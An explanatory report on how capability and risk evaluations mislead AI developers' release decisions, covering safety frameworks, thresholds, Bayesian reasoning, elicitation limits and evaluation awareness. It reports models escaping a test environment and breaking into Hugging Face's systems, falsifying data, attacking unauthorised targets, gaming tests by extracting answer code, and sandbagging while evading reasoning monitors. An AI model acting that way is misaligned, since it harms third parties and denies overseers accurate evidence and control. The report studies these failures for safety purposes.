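# How misleading capability and risk evaluations distort AI developers' release decisions

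## What does a developer decide at release, and how can an evaluation mislead it?

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff test what the model can do, especially whether it could help someone cause serious harm, such as by breaking into computer systems or making a biological weapon. They use the results, along with what they know about likely attackers and the product's protections, to judge how dangerous a release would be and decide how widely to offer the model. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve companies published policies for managing catastrophic risks, usually called frontier safety frameworks ("frontier" means the most capable models of the day). California and the European Union have since tied legal duties to these documents (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*).

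A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. A risk assessment judges how likely and how large the harm from a release would be, based on evaluations, threat information (evidence about who might misuse a model and what they can already do) and the strength of the safeguards. A developer can therefore run a sound capability evaluation and still judge the risk badly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) explains that general risk-management standards instead use "risk evaluation" to mean the stage at which an organisation decides whether a risk is acceptable.

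This report also distinguishes testing errors from decision errors. A false alarm is a test result that signals an absent danger, and a miss is one that fails to signal a danger that is present. Over-restriction means withholding or limiting a model more than its true risk warrants, and under-restriction means releasing it with fewer limits than that risk warrants. False alarms tend to produce over-restriction and misses tend to produce under-restriction, but a decision can be wrong even when the test is accurate. For instance, a developer might over-restrict a model by overlooking that attackers already have an equally good tool.

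### The release options

The most cautious choice is to withhold the model. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT‑6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

A developer can instead give access to selected partners. In November 2026 OpenAI offered GPT‑6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and planned to give more approved customers access over the following weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*.

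In a release with safeguards, the developer opens the model to the public but tries to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and monitors accounts for misuse. A jailbreak is a way of getting the model to do what these measures should block. In a full release, the developer drops the special restrictions, so anyone can use the ability in question.

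A developer can go further and publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and strip out its refusals. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) point out in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that attackers are then in essentially the same position as the people who tested the model.

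The options differ in how easily a developer can correct a mistake. It can release a withheld model next month, though the benefits of having it sooner are lost. It can tighten the filters on a public product within hours, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. So the same uncertainty about a model may justify releasing it with filters but rule out releasing its weights.

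Withholding a model does not eliminate the risk either, because employees and automated systems inside the company still use it. OpenAI distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Models can cause harm even in the early stages. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped their isolated environment during an internal security test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, describes the incident.

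### From a test score to a decision

Suppose a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity test. Barnett and Thiergart use this figure to show how little follows directly from such a score. A tester can predict that the model will do about as well on further questions from the same set. But to claim, for example, that "this model can break into a company network", the tester must assume that the questions represent real attacks well. The claim also depends on elicitation, the effort made to bring out the model's full ability. This includes the tools the model had, the number of attempts, the quality of the prompts, and any training for the task.

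The capability claim then needs a threat scenario, meaning a particular kind of actor who wants a particular harmful outcome. CSIS describes the actor's expertise, money, materials, staff, and equipment as rungs on a ladder leading to a gate, the point at which the outcome becomes feasible for that actor. Every actor already has some rungs, and a model may add others. How much the model helps depends on which rungs were missing. A model can explain uranium enrichment but can't supply centrifuges or uranium, so its explanation helps a novice very little but might help a state that already has the relevant industry. CSIS therefore wants testers to record who the actor is, what the actor already has, which bottleneck the model eases, and which human and physical constraints remain.

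The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond a baseline, which is what people achieve without the model or with the models and tools they already have. Testers often measure uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the model than without it. The uplift measured for the same model can differ greatly depending on whether the comparison group gets a search engine, last year's model or nothing.

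Next the developer estimates how much of the added danger its safeguards would stop. This requires a second round of testing, on the safeguards instead of the model, and a guess about how hard attackers will try. The developer then weighs the remaining risk against the benefits of release. Much of this reasoning appears in the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its abilities, tests and safeguards.

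A mistake at any of these steps affects all the later ones, and outsiders can't easily tell where it occurred. For example, the claim that a model poses a serious cyber risk may rest on a high test score, a pessimistic view of attackers or doubts about a filter. The remedy would be a better test in the first case, better information about attackers in the second and a better filter in the third.

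### Capability thresholds in the developers' policies

Safety policies settle part of this reasoning in advance. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In the version that Stelling and colleagues adopt from older high-risk industries, a company first states how much risk it will tolerate. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection. If the sign reaches its threshold, the protection must meet the standard, and if it cannot, the company pauses.

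Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to have a rule close to this. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to deploy a model if the model's abilities were far enough from the thresholds, or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), were in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had also originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

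Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), effective from July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The thresholds remain, but they now trigger partly a plan and partly a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical, which apply across several areas.

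| Policy | Threshold | What the developer commits to or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3: filters, exemptions for trusted users, continual search for jailbreaks, security controls |
| Anthropic | A substitute for the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | The same protections over a wider range of uses; warnings and advice to policymakers |
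| Anthropic | AI systems with enough access and independence to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Published reports on the systems' abilities and tendencies, on monitoring and on overall risk |
| Anthropic | AI that can replace the company's researchers, or that doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of internal AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour, outside review |
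| OpenAI | High: could amplify existing pathways to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI | Critical: could open unprecedented new pathways to severe harm | Sufficient safeguards during development as well |

Cybersecurity is one of the areas OpenAI tracks, but Anthropic's list has no threshold for cyberattacks. The same cybersecurity test result can therefore trigger a formal obligation at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

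Anthropic's policy now also requires something closer to a full decision than a threshold can provide. In regular Risk Reports, the company must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Marginal risk analysis here means arguing that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems pose anyway. This sense of "marginal" is narrower than the one used above because it compares Anthropic's systems only with other AI systems, not with textbooks, search engines or hired experts.

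A threshold may be crossed without any test result. Under Anthropic's policy, the research threshold counts as met if the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of progress that is plausibly due to automated research. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a stock-market filing of November 10, 2026 in which Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models. The day before, in the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had put that model below the threshold but said this was uncertain. Zinner sees no contradiction, since the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

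Crossing a threshold also does not mean that the risk is high or that a model is dangerous to release, because the threshold is meant as an early warning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models and developers' claims about them, agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also called it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

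OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* introduced the current two levels, High and Critical, in April 2025. According to a forum analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, High biological and chemical ability calls for security controls and, for outside users, safeguards against misuse, while High ability in AI self-improvement calls only for security controls. The analysis also found that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical. When a model came near that level in August 2026, the company announced measures on the spot, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that it was revising the framework.

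Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Barnett and Thiergart single out its 2024 framework and Anthropic's first policy for openly relying on a "safety buffer." Testers look for weaker precursor abilities so that the company has time to prepare before dangerous ones emerge. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this buffer is dependable, because a model could go from precursor to dangerous abilities between tests, or a single advance could produce both at once.

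All of this leaves developers considerable discretion. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, many borrowed from fields like aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% and the highest was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate, and the frameworks often used words like "severe" and "acceptable" where they should have given a measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments rather than conduct, and they predate Anthropic's rewrite. But Anthropic concedes in the newer policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

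### When is restriction worth its cost?

A simple rule shows what a developer has to know. Let p be the probability that the model is dangerous, H the harm that follows if it is, r the share of that harm which restriction prevents, and B the benefit lost by restricting. Restriction is worth its cost when

p × H × r > B.

Dividing both sides by H × r gives a cut-off of B / (H × r), and restriction is worthwhile if p is above it. If the possible harm is 100 units, restriction would prevent half of it, and the benefit lost is 10 units, the cut-off is 10 / 50, or 20%. If the possible harm is four times as large and nothing else changes, the cut-off drops to 5%.

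H must count only marginal harm, excluding whatever attackers would have done anyway with existing tools. r falls if jailbreaks are easy, and it falls further if a rival will release an equally capable model next month. The prospect of a rival's release is the strongest part of Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, because a lone pause may prevent very little harm. But every company can make the same argument about its rivals, and Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let standards decline across the whole industry.

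B is easy to underrate when a model's ability sounds alarming. OpenAI's researchers used GPT‑6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, NDTV reported. A developer that keeps such a model from defenders leaves flaws like these unrepaired for longer. The developer also has its own stake in the decision. Sales and market position can inflate its view of B, and most of H would fall on other people, so it has reason to restrict the model too little. Fear of being blamed for a disaster encourages it to restrict the model more, and so may the publicity that comes with having a model too powerful to release.

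The remaining quantity, p, is the one that capability evaluations are supposed to inform. How far a result should move it depends on the test's error rates, through Bayes' rule:

p after a positive result = (p × c) / (p × c + (1 − p) × f),

where c is the share of dangerous models that the test catches and f the share of safe models that it wrongly flags. After a negative result the same formula holds with 1 − c in place of c and 1 − f in place of f.

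In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, so p starts at 10%. The example simplifies by treating every model as either dangerous or safe. A reliable test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. It flags 80 dangerous models and 180 safe ones, so the probability that a flagged model is dangerous is 80/260, about 31%. An alarm-prone test also catches 80% of the dangerous models but flags 60% of the safe ones. It flags 80 dangerous models and 540 safe ones, so the probability is 80/620, about 13%.

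| Test | Dangerous models caught | Safe models wrongly flagged | p after a positive result | p after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 80% | 20% | 31% | 3% |
| Alarm-prone | 80% | 60% | 13% | 5% |
| Insensitive | 40% | 20% | 18% | 8% |

With a cut-off of 20%, a positive result justifies restriction if it comes from the reliable test but not if it comes from the alarm-prone one. A developer who mistakes the alarm-prone test for the reliable one will, after a positive result, put p at 31% and restrict, when the evidence supports only 13%. It then gives up 10 units of benefit to prevent an expected 6.5 units of harm. It will make this mistake often, because the alarm-prone test flags 620 of the 1,000 models.

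The insensitive test, which catches only 40% of the dangerous models, can cause the reverse mistake. Suppose the possible harm is the larger one, so the cut-off is 5%. After a negative result from the reliable test, p is about 3%, and the developer should release the model. After a negative result from the insensitive test, p is still about 8%, because 60 of the 780 models that pass are dangerous. A developer who mistakes this test for the reliable one releases a model it should have restricted.

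No one misreports a score in either case. The developer's only error is in what it believes about the test. Both f and c are hard to know, because measuring them directly would require many models whose true danger was already established.

### What "we could not rule it out" means

Developers often report an inconclusive result. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still under development. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI's evidence was a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work with it that did not yet meet the new controls. Anthropic had used similar wording in May 2025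 when it applied its stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

The statement "we could not rule it out" is partly a finding about the model, since a developer would not need to say it of a model that fails at everything. But it also depends on whether the test could have ruled the danger out. With the same 10% prior, a cut-off of 5%, and a test that wrongly flags 20% of safe models, the test must catch at least about 62% of dangerous models for a negative result to bring p below the cut-off. If it catches fewer, no result can rule the danger out, and the developer would have to make the same statement even about a harmless model. If the starting probability is 30%, the test must catch about 90%.

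The cut-off matters just as much. If the possible harm is so large that the cut-off falls to 0.2%, the test in the first example would have to catch nearly 99% of dangerous models. That is hard to achieve when, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, testers have no principled way of telling whether they have brought out everything a model can do. Success on a test proves that a model has an ability, but failure may only mean that nobody tried hard enough to elicit it. Under the decision rule, the developer should restrict the model anyway if H really is that large and restriction would prevent a good share of it. But the developer cannot then claim that the test showed the need for restriction.

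On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the Critical threshold. By September 1 the company had run more evaluations, and its *Path to Astra* records the conclusion that Astra did meet the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. This result supported the precaution, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the August 7 wording, which would have applied equally well to a model that further tests cleared. To tell the two situations apart, an outsider would have needed to know how often the tests flag a safe model and how often they pass an unsafe one.

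## Why do evaluations understate what a model can do?

A capability evaluation sets only a lower bound on a model's ability, because a model may fail a test that it could pass with better elicitation. A developer that wants to release a model without special protections needs an upper bound, because it has to believe that no likely attacker will get more out of the model than its own testers did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls the company's results a lower bound and says that better prompts, further training, longer runs, or different scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) might raise them.

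Testers approximate the upper bound of a model's ability by trying about as hard as a capable attacker would and leaving a margin. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) points out that ordinary benchmarks measure average performance over many tasks, and nobody can step in each time something goes wrong. A few attempts may be enough to find the most a model can do, as long as a person clears away refusals, CAPTCHAs and broken infrastructure unrelated to the ability being tested. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites 2024 work by METR in which changing the elicitation method shifted results on some tasks much more than changing the model version.

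### Tools, attempts and lost answers

Some of the clearest public examples of weak elicitation are now dated. They come from *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a June 2025 audit of the main AI companies' test reports by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch. He calls them "cherry-picked", so they show how large the errors can get but not how common they are.

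The largest error came from missing tools. Meta ran a set of cybersecurity tests called CyberSecEval 2, got low scores, and concluded that language models at the time were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence. When other researchers reran the tests and let the models reason step by step and use tools, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. According to the companion post *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Meta acknowledged the missing tools as a limitation in the next version of its tests but used the same method again.

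Anthropic's case is less clear. In Anthropic's tests on a subset of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 and its successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24. METR had earlier got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same subset. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models. In its report, Anthropic attributed the gap between testers to differences in infrastructure, said its scores were "not directly comparable" with METR's, and promised to reduce the differences. Stein-Perlman suspects that Anthropic elicited less of the model's capability, but admits to not having looked into how METR calculated its scores, which seemed complicated. Some of the gap may therefore come from scoring.

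Counting only one attempt can understate a model's ability as much as withholding tools does. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Even a model that succeeds on only one attempt in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts.

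Counting the best of ten attempts is a fair measure if the user can recognise a success. Someone trying to break into a computer can see at once which attack worked and ignore the nine that didn't. Someone with ten different laboratory protocols may have no easy way to find the good one. Anthropic had planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model with a 10% success rate can probably be improved easily. It later scored a standard software test on single attempts. Stein-Perlman thinks this was a mistake but says a reasonable person at Anthropic disagrees.

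Models also lose points for reasons that would hardly slow down a real user. They give up early or put a correct answer in the wrong format. In a simulated attack with several stages, they may never reach the stage that matters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking ability, on a simulated network that included industrial control equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so its failure revealed little about its skill with the industrial equipment.

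Refusals cause a similar problem, because a model that declines to answer scores the same as one that doesn't know. OpenAI avoids this in its biology tests by counting refusals as successes. This gives a cautious upper estimate, but it can also create a false alarm. GPT‑6 Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the large jump in the model's scores to those refusals.

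Outside testers can't always make this correction. When they tested Claude Fable 5, a general-release Anthropic model with input filters, the filters blocked some test questions. In Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these questions instead, and Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch only in a separate log entry. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

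### Computing budgets

Testers also have to decide when to stop a run. A model works by producing tokens, which are short pieces of text, and most tests cap how many it may use. In AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026), which raised the cap, models solved about 8% of the short hacking exercises only after using at least 10 million tokens, and some exercises took as many as 50 million. One simulated network attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it with a cap below 30 million tokens.

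AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows with the time a skilled person would need, raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, and in cybersecurity those tasks most resemble a serious attack.

A low cap on tokens shortens a model's time horizon, a common measure of ability. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds at a set rate, here 80%. When AISI raised the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the best models' horizon on hacking tasks rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed cap hides a growing share of what models can do and makes progress look slower. For models released over the previous year, the upward trend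 in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher cap.

A larger computing budget doesn't help on every test. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. In earlier work from March 2026, AISI described choosing a token cap as a trade-off between underestimating a model and paying for tokens that reveal nothing new. A score that is still rising when the run ends suggests that the cap was too low. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens, so they can't serve as an estimate of its maximum.

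### Time and access for outside testers

Developers often ask independent organisations to test a model before release. Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time than before, sometimes days instead of weeks. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, testers often share a single connection and quickly reach its usage limit. Good tests have also become expensive. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, said that a client wanted a test built on serious, unpublished software flaws, each of which can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

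The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that outside testers had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They argue that testers with three weeks or less fall back on existing benchmarks and basic prompting, and usually have no time to build scaffolding for the model, design new tests or repeat the ones that failed.

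The problem persisted with GPT‑6 Astra. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had three days with it. AISI ran out of time for some of its planned tests of whether monitors could catch Astra misbehaving on longer tasks.

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that companies, testers and regulators can say exactly what a tester received.

| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the company tells them | Time | Suited to |
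|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it, including a version without refusals; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Basic facts about training data, safeguards and internal results | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also retrain it on their own data and see the probabilities behind its answers | Also how the company ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in ability |
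| AL3 | Also inspect and alter its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the results |

Charnock and colleagues expect deeper access to reduce both false alarms and misses, because testers could rerun a surprising result and learn more about its context. They also say it could leak developers' trade secrets, take up staff time and delay releases. If testing takes weeks, the developer may also change the model so much that the released version is no longer the one outsiders tested. They think companies could offer AL2 today. The case for AL3 rests mostly on research with openly published models, because no outside evaluator had yet tried it on a closed one.

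Testers also depend on the goodwill of the companies they assess. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that companies grant access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side." When METR (2026) evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol, the predecessor of Astra, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

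### Models that recognise a test

A model may recognize that it is being tested, even when the tester has good tools and plenty of time. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

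This experiment measures whether models can spot a test when asked to, not whether they do so unprompted. The evidence on whether they then behave differently is mixed. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) relies on an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo, in which a model covertly misbehaved more often when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises work by Knecht and colleagues, who found at most small effects on the answers of openly published reasoning models. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models and different kinds of behaviour, but they rule out any simple correction that testers could apply to every score.

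A model that recognizes it is in a capability evaluation might hold back, which lowers its score, or use that knowledge to cheat, which raises the score. Such recognition makes alignment assessments, which judge how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do, even less reliable. These assessments matter for release decisions because a model may cause harm that no user asked for.

Apollo's results for Astra show how a model's awareness of being evaluated can make its results hard to interpret. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT‑5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning referred to being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and in 51% at the maximum. Because Astra showed so much awareness and Apollo had so little time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial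 evidence for or against the model's alignment.

OpenAI had some evidence for a more favourable reading. It simulated 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks and counted 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. The reduction was about as large among the tasks where neither model mentioned a test. However, a model could recognise a test without mentioning it, and this check would not exclude those cases.

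A model that recognizes a test can look worse than it is, as well as better. In AISI's simulated hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets it had no permission to attack, and it often considered that the environment might be fake. If it attacks only when it correctly identifies a simulation, the exercises overstate the danger in real use. AISI had not determined whether this was the case when OpenAI released the model on September 3. Six days later, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The comparison with Sol is decent evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol under similar conditions, but much weaker evidence of how often Astra will misbehave in real use.

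Other evaluators and developers have also become more cautious. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes a case, recorded by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had left it less certain how its models behave.

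### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether Astra could do this by instructing it to underperform and hide it. Astra complied, and monitors that read its reasoning missed most cases, although they had caught GPT‑5.6 Sol almost every time on one of the same tests. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that such findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade its monitors.

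*What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that a model which notices every distinction its evaluator notices can behave exactly like a model that lacks the ability being tested. Testing such a model harder won't expose it, though a more perceptive evaluator might. Anyone who concludes from behaviour alone that a model can't do something is therefore assuming that the model is cooperating.

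The argument shows that it is possible for a model to conceal its abilities, but it is far from showing that current models do so unprompted. Missing tools and low token caps are known to have lowered published scores. A developer that wants a more accurate result today will probably gain most by providing the missing tools and raising the caps, but neither change would help against a future model that had a reason to hide its abilities.

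### What the companies left unexplained in 2025

Besides poor elicitation, Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that the companies did not explain how they got from their scores to the conclusion that a model was safe. OpenAI's o3 equalled or beat human experts on three of four biology tests and came close to the maximum on the other. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not say which result would have led it to conclude that they already could. Google DeepMind published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests in chemistry and biology without comparing them with human performance. Anthropic stated that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its threshold for biological weapons but mostly did not explain which tests led to that conclusion.

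OpenAI's research agent, Deep Research, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises without internet access, but OpenAI still reported no dangerous cybersecurity ability. OpenAI said its models did not succeed "sufficiently" at these exercises and could not complete realistic network scenarios without being given the solution code. The second reason is a serious argument, because a real attack requires many steps in a row and an exercise may test only one. But OpenAI did not say what score would have been sufficient, so Stein-Perlman and other outsiders could not tell whether 70% was far below the threshold or just short of it.

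These omissions made the companies' safety claims impossible to check, though not necessarily false. The claims soon changed. According to Stein-Perlman's follow-up, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all began to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities and that the companies relied on filters and security to prevent misuse.

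The 2026 system cards answer part of the complaint. OpenAI reports that Astra scored above the company's indicative thresholds on three of four biology tests and that two of those tests may be saturated, so it is treating the model as High as a precaution. It adds that laboratory studies could later overturn this conclusion. Readers can at least follow this reasoning. For the Critical level, though, OpenAI returns to the older kind of argument. It concluded that Astra does not need Critical safeguards in biology because none of its four current tests reached the Critical threshold, although the same document describes test results as lower bounds.

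### When would a better test change the decision?

Weak elicitation leads to a wrong decision only if a better test would have shown that the model crosses a threshold. Suppose a developer must add safeguards once a model can reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours. AISI's higher token cap multiplied the best models' time horizon by about seven. With the same increase, a model that scores 2 hours under the low cap might reach 14 hours, still far below the threshold, but one that scores 6 hours might reach 42, and the developer would have released it without the required safeguards.

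Meta's error turned out to be harmless. Stein-Perlman, who condemns the company's tests, also says the model did not have dangerous cyber abilities. Meta's conclusion was correct, but its test could not have supported it and would have cleared a dangerous model just as readily.

When METR evaluated GPT‑5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. For instance, it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, here the length of software task it completes half the time, depended almost entirely on how the testers treated the cheating.

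| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure | About 11 hours (95% interval 5 to 40) |
| Discarded | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It still judged that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested it was not far ahead of existing models. Relying on such evidence when a test fails is reasonable as long as progress is steady. It would work badly for a model that departed sharply from the trend, and developers most need to catch such models.

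Anthropic often argues that a model is safe to release by comparing it with another model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 says the model does not advance the company's capability frontier, and Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which was already on general release. This kind of argument can hold even if testers failed to elicit the models' full capabilities, provided they fell short by about the same amount on both. It also requires that the stronger model was safe to release with the same safeguards. That condition did not hold in 2025, when Anthropic repeatedly observed that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4 but had already said that Opus 4 might be dangerous. Sonnet 4 could have been weaker than Opus 4 and still dangerous.

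An understated score also matters less when a developer has already applied its strongest safeguards, since a higher score would change little until the next threshold. And testers only need to draw out as much capability as attackers will be able to. Some attackers can't afford a 50-million-token run now, but the price per token keeps falling, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep working on it for years.

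Better elicitation therefore matters most when a model is close to a threshold and the safeguards for that threshold are not yet in place. Gemini 2.5 Pro was in roughly that position in 2025. Without internet access, it solved 4 of the 12 hardest problems in DeepMind's new cybersecurity test, which was apparently enough to set off the company's early warning. DeepMind concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but that a revised version might within months. Stein-Perlman expected that better scaffolding and tools would already have raised the score considerably, but DeepMind's report did not describe its elicitation in enough detail to confirm or refute this.

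## Why do evaluations overstate the danger, and did that happen with Claude Mythos?

A test result can be a lower bound on a model's ability and still exaggerate the danger, because the bound applies to the tested task and the danger depends on a real attack, which is usually harder. Testers can also mislead themselves or their readers by how they define success and which successes they report.

### How tests and reports exaggerate

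AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many connected steps. The Last Ones, the main range in its April 2026 results, has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the range has no active defenders, lacks defensive tools that real networks often have, and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts. A model can therefore finish the range even if it sets off alerts that might lead a real company's security team to catch it early.

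Testers often also switch off a model's refusals and filters. This lets them measure more of the model's ability, but the public can't normally use the version they tested.

The test task may be easier than the real one. Anthropic tested whether its models could turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages, into working attacks. Anthropic says in the Claude Mythos Preview system card that the test left out the browser's process sandbox, a barrier meant to contain a compromised page, and other layers of defence. Success in this test therefore does not show that a model could take over a Firefox user's computer.

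A model may also score well on tests built on published flaws because it remembers the solutions. OpenAI reported that GPT‑6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks on known flaws. It scored 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

Cheating and shortcuts can also inflate a score. ExploitGym, another test of this kind, asks a model to break in through a given flaw and retrieve a secret string. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview retrieved the string in 226 tasks but used the intended flaw in only 157. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 36 and 15. Counting every retrieved string raises both models' scores, but it raises the weaker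 model's proportionally more, so Mythos Preview's lead shrinks from about ten times to about six. A real attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked, so the larger count is better for some purposes.

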